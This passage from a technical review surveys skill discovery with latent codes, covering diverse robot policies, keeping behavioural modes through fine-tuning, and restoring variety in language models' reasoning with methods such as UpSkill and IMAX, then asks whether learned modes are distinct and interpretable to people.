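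On the usual Elo scale, the last 140 points mean winning about 69% of games against the version without z. The penalty added much more, 380 points. These tests used one map, one of the game's three races and a shorter training run. They show that practising many human strategies made the agent stronger, but they didn't measure diversity, so we don't know how many of those strategies it could still play well.

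AlphaStar played its official matches without a strategy summary and ranked above 99.8% of human players. The summary was therefore useful mainly during training, where it kept the agent practising strategies it would otherwise have dropped. The agent also trained against a large, varied league of other agents, which was another source of diversity.

#### Several solutions as training data for robots

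Yang and colleagues use human recordings in a similar way, and seek diversity only among successful runs. Successful human demonstrations serve as a stand-in for the states that good solutions visit. Their method has three stages:

1. An encoder sorts the states in the demonstrations into three patterns for each task.
2. A policy learns by cloning to act out whichever pattern its code names.
3. Reinforcement learning improves each pattern with the task reward alone.

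The last stage has no diversity bonus, so nothing pushes the policy away from states that its solutions share. But nothing rewards it for keeping them apart either, and the patterns could merge. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how strongly the others can pull on any one pattern. The pull is at most

√B · √(δ₀ + √(E/2)),

where δ₀ is the chance that the cloned policy produces a different pattern from the one requested, E limits how far reinforcement learning can move the policy, and B limits the size of the updates. The limit is loose. With δ₀ and E both at 0.02, it is still 35% of √B. The proof also assumes that every path from one solution to another leads through failures. This is plausible for turning a book clockwise or anticlockwise into a holder, but not for a task with a continuous range of good grasps.

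To close a stove door with a cup in the way, the robot either pushed the cup forward or picked it up and put it down further back. Across the tasks, the average distance between trajectories rose from 10.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 26.4, and the variance of their end points rose almost 13-fold. The variance of their directions hardly changed, from 0.083 to 0.085, so the size of the improvement depends greatly on the measure.

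The purpose of all this was to produce training data for larger models. Yang and colleagues generated data for 90 simulated tasks in two ways, in about equal amounts, and pretrained two vision-language-action models on each set. After brief further training on human demonstrations of four new groups of tasks, the average success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | No pretraining on the 90 tasks | Data with one solution per task | Data with several solutions |
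|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.2 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| OpenVLA | 5.9 | 9.4 | 16.7 |

The more diverse data gave better results in all four groups for both models, though some gains were tiny. OpenVLA went from 19% to 34% on tasks with new goals but only from 3.0% to 3.7% on tasks with new objects. Success rates were low throughout, and the comparison doesn't show whether a model needs distinct solutions or would gain as much from random variation around a single one.

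The method can find only patterns in the demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues observe that people tend to demonstrate a few efficient strategies. *DIDI* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also ties diversity to recordings, but it keeps an explicit diversity bonus. A generative model trained on the recordings corrects each behaviour the policy produces, making it more like something the recordings could contain.

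### Keeping variety through fine-tuning

A robot policy trained by imitation may have several modes, meaning clearly different ways of acting in the same situation. Fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning often leaves only one. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) try to find the modes first and then preserve them during fine-tuning.

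Longhini and colleagues start from a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into an action. Different noise can give different actions, but the policy draws new noise at every step, so no single input corresponds to a whole way of doing the task. They freeze this policy and train a small *steering policy*, which receives a code z and chooses the noise. Training begins as ordinary skill discovery, except that the agent can choose only among actions that the pretrained policy can produce. Once different codes produce distinct behaviours, fine-tuning begins, with the task reward added to the skill-discovery bonus.

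As a check, they ran the discovery stage on policies trained on demonstrations with one, two and four known modes. The estimated mutual information was 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 nats. Perfect codes would give log 1, log 2 and log 4, or 0, 0.69 and 1.39 nats, so the last two estimates are low, but all three are in the right order.

The next table shows the results of fine-tuning by steering, with and without the codes and bonus. Each cell gives the overall success rate and the number of modes in which the robot succeeded at least 80% of the time, averaged over three runs:

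| Task | Possible modes | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With codes and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, reach | 2 | 32%, 0 | 98%, 2 | 100%, 2 |
| Arm, lift | 2 | 14%, 0 | 78%, 0.7 | 88%, 1.7 |
| Arm, avoid obstacles | 24 | 94%, 20 | 100%, 2 | 100%, 10 |
| Four-legged robot, walk to a goal | 4 | 41%, 0 | 100%, 1 | 97%, 3.7 |
| Kitchen, three subtasks in any order | 24 | 0%, 0 | 99%, 1 | 82%, 2.3 |

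The method kept more modes in four of the five tasks, and in the other, the first, there was no loss to prevent. It did not keep all of them. In the obstacle task, the clearest example, the pretrained policy already solved 20 modes, of which half remained with the bonus and a tenth without it. Longhini and colleagues think the task reward favours some routes there because they are shorter. In the kitchen task, keeping one or two extra modes lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points.

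On the four-legged robot, neither a bonus for random actions nor a bonus for new states could replace the latent code, and both ended with a single mode. But a different fine-tuning method, which adds small corrections to the pretrained policy's actions, kept 3.7 modes on this robot without any bonus. Small corrections leave most of the original behaviour in place, which may be enough when the new task is close to the old one.

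When the task moves further from the demonstrations, steering alone can fail. In a simple navigation test with four goals, Longhini and colleagues rotated the goals by 45 degrees. Fine-tuning by steering with the codes and bonus then succeeded in only 33% of runs, although its paths still covered several modes. The small-corrections method with the same bonus had a 100% success rate and kept all four modes.

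## Can latent codes restore variety to language models' reasoning?

Language models can lose variety through fine-tuning, much as robot policies do. Developers often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and programming problems. The trained model is more often right at the first attempt, but its later attempts tend to resemble the first. In 2026 several groups tried to restore variety by giving the model a code, as in skill discovery, and training it to reason differently under each one.

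### Why checkable answers narrow a model

In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. A checker gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

This formula gives no extra reward for finding a second correct approach. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a 70% probability to "yes" being correct and 30% to "no". Training by imitation would preserve those proportions, but training for reward pushes the model to answer "yes" every time, because that is right most often. This loss of variety also slows further learning, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

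Some of the narrowing affects words that hardly matter. GRPO gives the same credit to every *token* (a word or part of a word) in a successful answer, including an opening such as "Let" or "To". In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) found that the most common opening became steadily more likely during training.

Supervised training can have the same effect. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained models on paths through small graphs, where the first step is a fork with no sign of which branch is right. The chance of success in a single attempt rose steadily, but the chance of at least one success in many attempts rose and then fell. When the training solutions ran backwards from the target, the models had no fork to guess at, and both chances stayed near 100%. The researchers saw the same contrast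 under reinforcement learning.

They also trained models on maths solutions, half in prose and half in computer code. The models' solutions became much less varied when each training problem had only one kind of solution, but only slightly less varied when each had both.

### What another attempt is worth

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

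pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers usually estimate pass@k by collecting n answers, checking which are correct, and computing the share of possible sets of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 196 of the 252 possible sets of five contain at least one correct answer, so pass@5 is about 78%.

Two models can have the same pass@1 and very different pass@5. If a model has an even chance on every problem, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@5 is 97%. If it always solves the same half of the problems, both are 50%. Shah and colleagues describe the cost of similar attempts with a rough rule, in which k attempts are worth about

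k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their successes. With a correlation of 0.5, five attempts are worth about 1.7.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, summarise earlier evidence that reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k when k is large. However, in *INFUSER* (2026), a trained model stayed ahead of its original version on four maths tests for up to 128 attempts, though it lost its lead at four attempts on a test of general reasoning.

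Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of variety. Random guessing on a four-option question gives a pass@16 of 99%, and pass@k can rise just because a model becomes more accurate. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) separates variety from accuracy by taking eight correct solutions per method for each problem and counting the different strategies among them. The researchers used a program to count the strategies and checked its results against the judgements of two human annotators.

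The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. This may help little after training has reduced the variety of a model's outputs. In the game-playing tests of *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a higher temperature made the original model's play more varied but had little effect on the fine-tuned model's.

### UpSkill's numbered strategies

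UpSkill puts a short label such as "Strategy 3" in front of each question. During training, the label's number, z, is drawn at random from 1 to N, with N = 5 in the main experiments. To get five attempts at a problem, the user asks the question once with each label.

The model earns the usual reward for a correct answer plus a bonus for answers that are specific to their number. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the bonus is proportional to

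Σₜ log [ p(yₜ | x, z, earlier tokens) / ((1/N) Σ_z′ p(yₜ | x, z′, earlier tokens)) ].

Suppose a token has a probability of 60% under strategy 3 and 15% under each of the other four. Its average probability is 24%, so it adds log(0.6/0.24) ≈ 0.92 nats. The formula has the same form as the reward in DADS, with the next token in place of the next state. It needs no separate discriminator, because the language model supplies all the probabilities.

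The sum only approximates the mutual information between the number and the answer. With five numbers, the mutual information is at most log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, but the sum can be larger because the average gives all five equal weight even when the earlier tokens have already revealed which one is in use.

#### When different answers raise pass@k

Shah and colleagues prove that mutual information and pass@k are linked under two assumptions. The first is that the strategies, averaged together, give the same answers with the same probabilities as the original model. The second is that a strategy which changes the answers must also change the chance of success, so that

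|a_z − a| ≥ η δ_z,

where a_z is the success rate of strategy z, a is that of the original model, δ_z is the total variation distance between their answers, and η is a positive constant.

An example with two attempts at one problem shows why this helps. If the original model succeeds half the time, its pass@2 is 75%. Two strategies with success rates of 90% and 10% have the same average, but trying each once raises pass@2 to 91%. If both strategies succeed half the time, pass@2 stays at 75%, even if their wording is very different.

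The theorem puts limits on how much of the gap between the original pass@k and 100% the strategies close. If I is the mutual information, this share is at least

1 − exp(−kη²I² / 2φ²), where φ = k log k / (k − 1),

and at most 1 − exp(−kI / 4(1−u)²), where u is the success rate of the best strategy. For five strategies with the maximum information, the guaranteed share is 33% if η is 0.5 but only 1.6% if η is 0.1. Most of the guarantee therefore comes from the second assumption, which fails if the strategies differ only in style.

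#### Arithmetic

In the first test, a very small network had to pick one of three digits as a target and combine the other two to make it, for example by writing 2 + 3 for the digits 2, 3 and 5. With ordinary GRPO, the network settled on one answer per puzzle, so pass@1 and pass@5 were both 0.793. With UpSkill, pass@5 rose to 0.897, but pass@1 fell to 0.390. The strategies specialised in different operations, and one used only division and remainders.

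Shah and colleagues got better results from a simpler change, training the same starting network with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty and no bonus for distinct strategies, pass@5 was between 0.927 and 0.944 and pass@1 was about 0.91. Adding the bonus lowered pass@5 by 1.2 percentage points on average, even at its best setting, although it helped a weaker starting network by about 3 points.

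#### Word problems

The main test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. These are the results in percent, using the run with the highest pass@5 in each case:

| Model | Measure | Original | Correctness reward only | With numbered strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | pass@1 | 53.4 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| | pass@5 | 86.0 | 89.8 | 93.0 |
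| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | pass@1 | 77.0 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| | pass@5 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | pass@1 | 31.2 | 36.2 | 20.4 |
| | pass@5 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 60.6 |

Qwen improved on both pass@1 and pass@5. Llama's gain in pass@5 over ordinary training was four of the 500 problems, but its pass@1 was 6 points lower. The distilled model, a small one trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, performed worse after training than before.

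Shah and colleagues report average gains of about 3 points in pass@5 for Qwen and Llama, but these averages exclude runs in which accuracy did not improve or the strategies did not become distinct. They tried four settings of UpSkill on each model, and after the exclusions three runs remained for Qwen, one for Llama and one for the distilled model. Failed runs often earned a high bonus by producing a different kind of gibberish for each number. Some of the ordinary training runs failed too. The results therefore show what UpSkill can do when training works, and a user should not expect the same gains from a single run.

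When the researchers removed the correctness reward and kept only the bonus, Qwen's pass@5 still rose from 86.0% to 91.2%, and its pass@1 rose from 53.4% to 61.6%. The theorem cannot explain the pass@1 gain, because its first assumption is that the average success rate stays fixed.

The gains did not carry over to programming. On the HumanEval coding test, Qwen did about as well with numbered strategies as with ordinary training, and Llama's pass@5 fell from 72.6% before any training to 68.3%. Increasing the number of strategies to 10 or 20 did not raise pass@k on GSM8K.

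### IMAX's trained prefixes

Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, leave the language model unchanged and train only the codes placed before the question. Each code is a *soft prefix*, a sequence of 32 vectors that the model processes as if they were words. A prefix starts as a written instruction, for example to introduce variables and solve equations, or to split the problem into cases. Training then adjusts its vectors directly.

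Their method, IMAX, applies the variational bound from skill discovery to whole answers. A classifier guesses the prefix from the question and the answer, and the reward is

R + 0.01 log q(z|x,y),

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct prefix.

Xu and colleagues trained two prefixes on 7,500 maths problems, then made two attempts with each. These are the pass@4 scores on the MATH-500 test, in percent, with GRPO as the learning algorithm:

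| Model | Original | Prefixes, no classifier | Prefixes, with classifier | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.6 | 49.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 52.0 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.6 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 74.2 |

The classifier reward added more than 10 points for the two smaller models but less than 1 for the largest, where the standard error is about 2 points. On three other maths tests, its effect ranged from −1.2 to +2.9 points. For the largest model, training the whole network also gave much better individual answers, with an average accuracy of 65% on MATH-500 compared with 41% for IMAX. However, IMAX cost three to six times less and did better over many attempts. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it overtook full training on MATH-500 when allowed more than four attempts.

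Differences between the prefixes may not have caused the gains. Xu and colleagues also trained the smallest model with a single prefix, so the classifier had only one possible answer. This version scored 58.6%, close to the scores with two prefixes (60.0%) and four (58.4%), and 9 points more than two prefixes without the classifier. The low score without the classifier may therefore reflect an unlucky training run. The published standard errors cannot show whether it does, because they measure variation between test problems, not between training runs.

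### Can a bare number carry a strategy?

Before training any prefixes, Xu and colleagues put written instructions or plain numbers in front of questions to a small maths model. On three tests, the instructions clearly raised pass@k for small and moderate k, and the numbers rarely did nearly as well, but the instructions' advantage shrank as k grew. The instructions also raised the average accuracy of single answers, so part of their benefit came from better reasoning rather than variety.

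A label like "Strategy 3" therefore means almost nothing to the model at first, so training has to give it a meaning. This happened in the arithmetic puzzle, where one number came to stand for division. But UpSkill's bonus rewards any difference, and a new tone or format is probably easier to learn than a new way of solving the problem. A written instruction avoids this difficulty because the model has already learned what the words mean. Similarly, inoculation prompts worked better when they elicited the behaviour before training.

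A pretrained model also gains little from using a new code. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) describes this as an extreme form of latent collapse. The paper aims to split a model's existing answers into strategies without changing the overall mix, but the model already produces that mix without a code when training starts.

To fix this, they put more weight on tokens that the original model finds hard to predict, which tend to be the ones that determine its strategy. In the simplest version, the weight is proportional to −log p(token). If −log p is 2 for the first token of a four-token answer and 0.1 for each of the others, the first token receives 87% of the weight. The code can then be useful by predicting the choice of strategy.

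Altabaa and Lafferty tested this on six families of synthetic problems, such as sorting lists and finding paths, where a program could identify which strategy was used. With the new weighting, a code taken from one problem usually produced the same strategy on a related problem, but the same code could mean different things in different families. With standard training, the code was either unused or unrelated to strategy. They suggest using such codes for exploration in reinforcement learning but have not tested the idea.

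### A choice at every token

In *OLLM*, Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026) give their options-based language model ten codes for each token instead of one code for the whole answer. A small added network turns the chosen code into a vector that shifts the model's prediction of the next token. Unlike the options in earlier sections, each code lasts for only one step, so nothing keeps the model to a plan.

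Ordinary fine-tuning reached 51% on a set of olympiad-level maths problems. OLLM could reach about 70% "under optimal latent selection", but this is an upper bound. During training, the encoder that chooses the code sees the token the model has to predict, so the code can reveal information about that token. At inference, a separate policy must choose the code without seeing the token. The 70% figure shows that the ten options often include a good continuation, but it doesn't show whether the policy can find it. The paper leaves training that policy by reinforcement learning to future work.

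### Simpler sources of variety

An ordinary first word can partly serve the purpose of a latent code. Kim and No tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, where the most likely first token had an average probability of 65% and the twentieth most likely only 0.0013%. The model's accuracy was 87.7% when they forced it to start with the most likely token and 85.4% when they forced it to start with the twentieth, but the answers differed in content even when they excluded the first token from the comparison.

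Their method, REFT, picks four first tokens at random from the 20 most likely and divides the training answers equally among them. They compared it with other ways of varying the answers during GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. These are the GSM8K scores, in percent:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 84.5 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
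| Higher temperature at uncertain tokens | 85.7 | 95.7 | 98.0 |
| Branching at uncertain tokens | 84.6 | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| Varied first tokens (REFT) | 86.3 | 96.1 | 99.4 |

REFT was the only alternative that beat ordinary GRPO at 64 attempts. The differences are small because the scores are close to 100%, but on four harder maths tests REFT raised the average pass@64 by about 3 points. Nguyen and colleagues found that varying the first token can also recover some of the lost variety in a trained model without retraining it. Kim and No did not include UpSkill or IMAX in their comparison, and the published scores can't be compared directly because the models and test conditions differ.

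Another approach is to ask the model for different strategies in words. Gurung and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model list several approaches to a programming problem, then write a solution for each. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions without the list, so it needed no code or special prompt afterwards. The test used problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. These are the average scores on two coding benchmarks that were not used in training, in percent:

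| Training solutions | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 64 independent attempts per problem at high temperature, correct ones only | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Four listed approaches per problem, correct solutions only | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| Four listed approaches per problem, incorrect solutions only | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

Training on even the incorrect solutions worked better than training on the correct ones from independent attempts, so the model must have learned from the range of approaches as well as from the right answers. Unlike a model with numbered strategies, though, this model gives the user no code for selecting an approach.

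## Are the learned modes distinct, and can people interpret them?

A person can choose sensibly between codes only if they know what each one will do. Papers on latent codes often call their modes distinct, meaningful or interpretable, and these words can stand for four different claims. In the room with four doors, they look like this:

| Claim | Test | A robot that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier can tell the modes apart | The classifier guesses the code from new runs | Every code leads to the north door |
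| Each mode is the same whenever its code is used | Researchers run one code from other starting points and in other surroundings | Code 1 leads east from the middle of the room but north from a corner |
| Changing the code changes one thing at a time | Researchers change one part of the code and measure everything that follows | The part that sets the speed also changes the door |
| A person can name the mode and predict what it will do | People predict the result of a code in a new situation | Each code has a reliable effect, but nobody can see a pattern in it |

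Most skill-discovery methods come close to running the first test during training, because they reward the policy when a discriminator correctly predicts the code. The second test is less common, and the third and fourth are rarer still. Park and colleagues ran the second on a simulated humanoid. With METRA, the humanoid's path under a given code changed with its starting position, while with GenDa the paths were much more alike. The behaviour that a METRA code produces can also change during training, so a name given to a skill halfway through may be wrong by the end.

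### Why distinct codes need not mean anything

Mutual information doesn't depend on how the codes or states are labelled. Swapping codes 1 and 3 everywhere leaves I(S;Z) unchanged. This is harmless in itself, because a user can learn the new numbering.

The states can also swap places, which is a bigger problem. Suppose the floor has 16 tiles in four rows, and each of four codes leads to a random tile from its own set of four. In one solution, code 1 covers the north-west quarter of the floor and the other codes cover the other quarters. In another, code 1 covers tiles 1, 7, 10 and 16, and the other codes' tiles are just as scattered. In both solutions the final tile identifies the code, so both score 2 bits, but a person would have to memorise the second. DIAYN's reward for random actions favours compact regions, but these need not match any human category.

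Continuous codes have a similar freedom. METRA's reward for a step is (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, where z is a random direction. Let R be any rotation. Then

(Rφ(s′) − Rφ(s))·(Rz) = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

Rotating the map and the codes together leaves every reward unchanged. It also preserves every distance on the map, so METRA's constraint still holds. If all directions are equally likely, the rotated codes have the same distribution as the originals. The first number of the code might therefore control how far east the robot goes in one solution and a mixture of east and north in another, equally good one.

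Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, conclude that mutual information mainly determines which behaviour goes with which code. Which behaviours the agent learns has to depend on something else, such as random exploration in DIAYN, or a set of human movements to imitate or a task reward in other methods. In their own method, GGSD, agents learn five or six skills by playing a game (boxing, wrestling or air hockey) against earlier versions of themselves, so a skill has to help them win as well as be recognisable.

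### One part of the code for each part of the state

Another way to remove this freedom is to tell the algorithm how the state divides into parts. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called DUSDi, which gives the code one part for each part of the state. In a car, one part of the code might govern the speed, another the steering and a third the headlights. The objective is to maximise

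Σᵢ [I(Sᵢ;Zᵢ) − λ I(S₋ᵢ;Zᵢ)],

where Sᵢ is one part of the state, Zᵢ is the matching part of the code, and S₋ᵢ is the rest of the state. The first term rewards control over the matching part, and the second penalises side effects. Some side effects are unavoidable, for example when a robot must move one object to reach another, so Hu and colleagues set λ to only 0.1.

Here are two ways to assign four codes to a car's speed and headlights:

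| Code | Disentangled | Entangled |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Slow, lights off | Slow, lights off |
| 0, 1 | Slow, lights on | Fast, lights on |
| 1, 0 | Fast, lights off | Fast, lights off |
| 1, 1 | Fast, lights on | Slow, lights on |

The columns differ only by a swap of two codes, so the mutual information between the whole code and the whole state is 2 bits in both. DUSDi's objective is 2 bits for the first column but only 1 bit for the second, because there the speed can't be predicted from the first part of the code alone.

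Hu and colleagues compared DUSDi with a method that used the same multi-part code but ordinary mutual information. They measured *disentanglement*, the extent to which each part of the code affects only one part of the state, and *informativeness*, how accurately the code predicts the states that the agent visits. Both scores are highest at 1:

| Environment | Disentanglement, DUSDi | Disentanglement, ordinary | Informativeness, DUSDi | Informativeness, ordinary |
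|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting game | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Ten agents, ten stations | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Household robot | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

A classifier could match codes to states nearly as well for the ordinary skills as for DUSDi's, but the ordinary skills were almost completely entangled. Classifier performance alone would not have shown most of this difference.

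Disentangled codes also helped an upper-level policy learn new tasks. A code with three parts of five values each has 125 possible combinations. If the parts act independently, the agent can try every value of every part in five trials and work out the other combinations. DUSDi did much better than earlier skill-discovery methods on most tasks that required controlling several things at once. It did about as well as they did on a walking robot, where the tasks mainly involved moving the body.

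However, the designer chooses the categories. The code has a part for headlights only because the designer listed headlights separately, and the disentanglement score uses the same list. Any value of that part could still mean "on". Camera images don't come with such a list, so Hu and colleagues first had to train another network to separate the objects, which they tried in one environment.

### Bringing in human categories

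In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) get the categories from a person during training. Their method, SRSD, starts as ordinary skill discovery. The person then assigns short segments of behaviour to categories, such as running or flipping backwards, or marks them as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. One part of the latent code specifies a category, and the policy earns an extra reward for behaviour that the network places in that category, so swapping two categories would lower the reward. The rest of the code is not tied to a category, so the robot can still learn several ways of running.

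Earlier methods asked people which of two segments they preferred, which becomes inefficient when there are many categories. Suppose half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over the categories. Asking for a label then yields a relevant category half the time, regardless of the number of categories. A comparison helps with a given category only if exactly one of the two segments belongs to it, which happens 22% of the time with four categories and 6% with sixteen. In a navigation test where each category was a sector of a circular room, the preference-based method left gaps once there were four or more sectors, while SRSD covered the sectors more evenly.

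The main tests used four simulated robots and 1,400 labels from a program instead of a person. After fine-tuning, SRSD was more likely than not to beat each earlier method on a given task. Before fine-tuning, its lead over the preference method was not statistically clear. Even with only 40 labels, its skills did better before fine-tuning than those of a method without feedback. But the program based its labels on the reward functions of the evaluation tasks, which gave SRSD a considerable advantage over methods without feedback.

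In a smaller test with human feedback, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, for a room with four target sectors. The resulting skills looked similar to those from simulated labels, although the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time. For example, the researchers often accepted a path that ended just outside a sector, while the program rejected it. No outside labellers took part, and nobody was asked to predict what a code would do.

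#### Distances measured in words

A language model can take over part of the human's role. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, kept an objective like METRA's but changed the measure of distance. GPT-4 Turbo describes each state in words, following a prompt from the user, and a second model turns each description into a vector e. The constraint for neighbouring states becomes

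‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 − cos(e,e′),

where cos(e,e′) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A robot arm that wobbles without changing the description moves no distance and earns nothing.

In one test, the prompt was to give the distance between the arm and a cube until they touched, and then the distance the cube had moved. The prompt therefore described much of the task. The learned skills moved the cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as those of the next best method. Other prompts kept a simulated ant mostly within one half of a plane, such as the northern half.

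The rotation argument still applies. Language determines which differences count, but z is a random direction, so its individual numbers have no fixed meaning. The researchers solved this practical problem by training another network to turn a description, such as the desired position of the cube, into a value of z. Users can then ask for a result without understanding z.

Several members of the team later argued in the GGSD paper that describing enough states in words becomes impractical as robots become more complex. Yang (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, uses pretrained models for the simpler job of scoring states as desirable or undesirable. This stopped a simulated cheetah from learning to roll around instead of running.

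### What the usual evidence can show

Most claims that skills are meaningful are based on pictures. A typical plot traces each skill's path across the floor in its own colour. It can show that different codes lead to different places and, with several runs per code, that each code produces similar paths from one starting point. But it leaves out posture and everything else not on the axes. Sharma and colleagues used such plots and videos to judge DADS's skills "predictable and stable". The plots of moved objects in *Language Guided Skill Discovery* use the best of four training runs for each method, so they don't show what a typical run produces.

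Two-dimensional projections of the codes are harder to interpret. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) reports that robot skills with similar movements or objects lie close together in its latent space, and describes this as agreement with human knowledge. As with InFOM's projections, similar postures alone could produce this pattern. The subgoal probes in internal RL were stronger evidence because the researchers knew the true subgoals and could measure the probes' accuracy.

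Another weakness of hand-picked examples is that people can name almost any movement after seeing it. One of GGSD's boxing skills raises the humanoid's arms in front of its body, which the paper describes as resembling a guard. The name is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether someone who knew only the name could predict what the humanoid would do next.

Rho and colleagues also measured how much GGSD skills differ in meaning. They used a vision-language model to describe videos of each skill, then calculated how far apart the descriptions were. GGSD scored about twice as high as the best earlier method on the ant and the humanoid, and 28% higher on a robot arm. Like the diversity scores that *VendiRL* discusses, this score depends on how difference is defined, in this case through the models used to write and compare the descriptions, and descriptions can differ without being accurate.

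### What UpSkill's strategies turned out to be

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues describe what UpSkill's five numbered strategies came to mean in one Llama model:

| Strategy | Typical answer | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chaotic, often refers to itself | 54.6 |
| 2 | Clean, step by step | 75.2 |
| 3 | More narrative, begins by restating the problem | 79.2 |
| 4 | Very long explanations | 76.4 |
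| 5 | Similar to strategy 2 | 72.2 |

A Qwen model's notable behaviours included answering in Spanish, in Chinese and in programming syntax. These modes are easy to name, but they differ in presentation rather than in how they solve the problem. Shah and colleagues observed that differences between tokens tended to reflect formatting or paraphrase, as in their main example, a question about three people's laundry. Strategies 1 and 3 both divide 400 by 4, halve 400 and subtract, but strategy 3 also uses letters for the unknowns. The strategy numbers clearly corresponded to different operations only in the small arithmetic puzzle.

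They also tried to reward differences in meaning. A separate network turned each complete answer into a vector, and the reward was an estimate of the mutual information between these vectors and the strategy numbers. With only 30 answers per question, the estimate was probably too noisy, and it often destabilised training. For some strategies, Qwen's answers became incoherent or repetitive.

### Does a mode need a name?

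Shah and colleagues don't regard this as a failure. They point out that anyone who wants an algebraic or geometric solution can ask for one. Numbered strategies are meant for users who want several different attempts and don't know which approaches suit the problem.

The same argument applies whenever a program chooses the code. Without a name for any behaviour, a damaged robot can try all five of its codes and keep the best, and an upper-level policy can learn from rewards which code to use. Requiring names could even exclude useful skills. Hussonnois and colleagues list as a limitation of SRSD that it learns only skills meaningful to people.

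A program still needs each code to behave consistently, and METRA's skills were of little use from random starting points because they behaved inconsistently. A person needs more than consistency if they must choose a code without trying it first or decide whether it is safe to run.

### Asking people to predict

A few studies have let people control learned codes. In *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (2021), participants steered a robot arm with a joystick that controlled a learned code. The arm sometimes did things they did not want, which the paper suggests confused them.

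GGSD's user study had better results. Five people, including two of the paper's authors, controlled a simulated ant or humanoid using one button for each skill. After reading brief tips and practising for at most five minutes, they guided the robots through mazes and pushed a cube, which the robots had never done in training. The average success rate was at least 84% on each of the three tasks.

They managed this even though the skills were not fully consistent. In boxing, switching from skill 5 to skill 2 makes the humanoid lean back, while switching from 2 to 5 produces a strong punch. Rho and colleagues suggest that people can cope with this if each button has only a few meanings. But the participants could watch the result of each press and correct their mistakes, so they did not have to predict much. Rho and colleagues did not test another method's skills on the same tasks, so we can't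 tell how much the games contributed.

A more convincing test would remove that feedback. Participants would first watch examples of each code. They would then see a robot in an unfamiliar starting position, be told the code, and choose which of four videos shows what happens next. All four videos would begin from that position, each under a different code, so that only knowledge of the code could help. Someone guessing would be right 25% of the time on average and have less than a 3% chance of getting at least 16 of 40 right. The test should include every code from several training runs, so that researchers cannot select the clearest ones.

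To test the names as well, one group could write a short description of each code, and a second group could make the same predictions from the descriptions alone. None of the skill-discovery studies described here ran such a test, although it would need little more than the videos many of them already publish.
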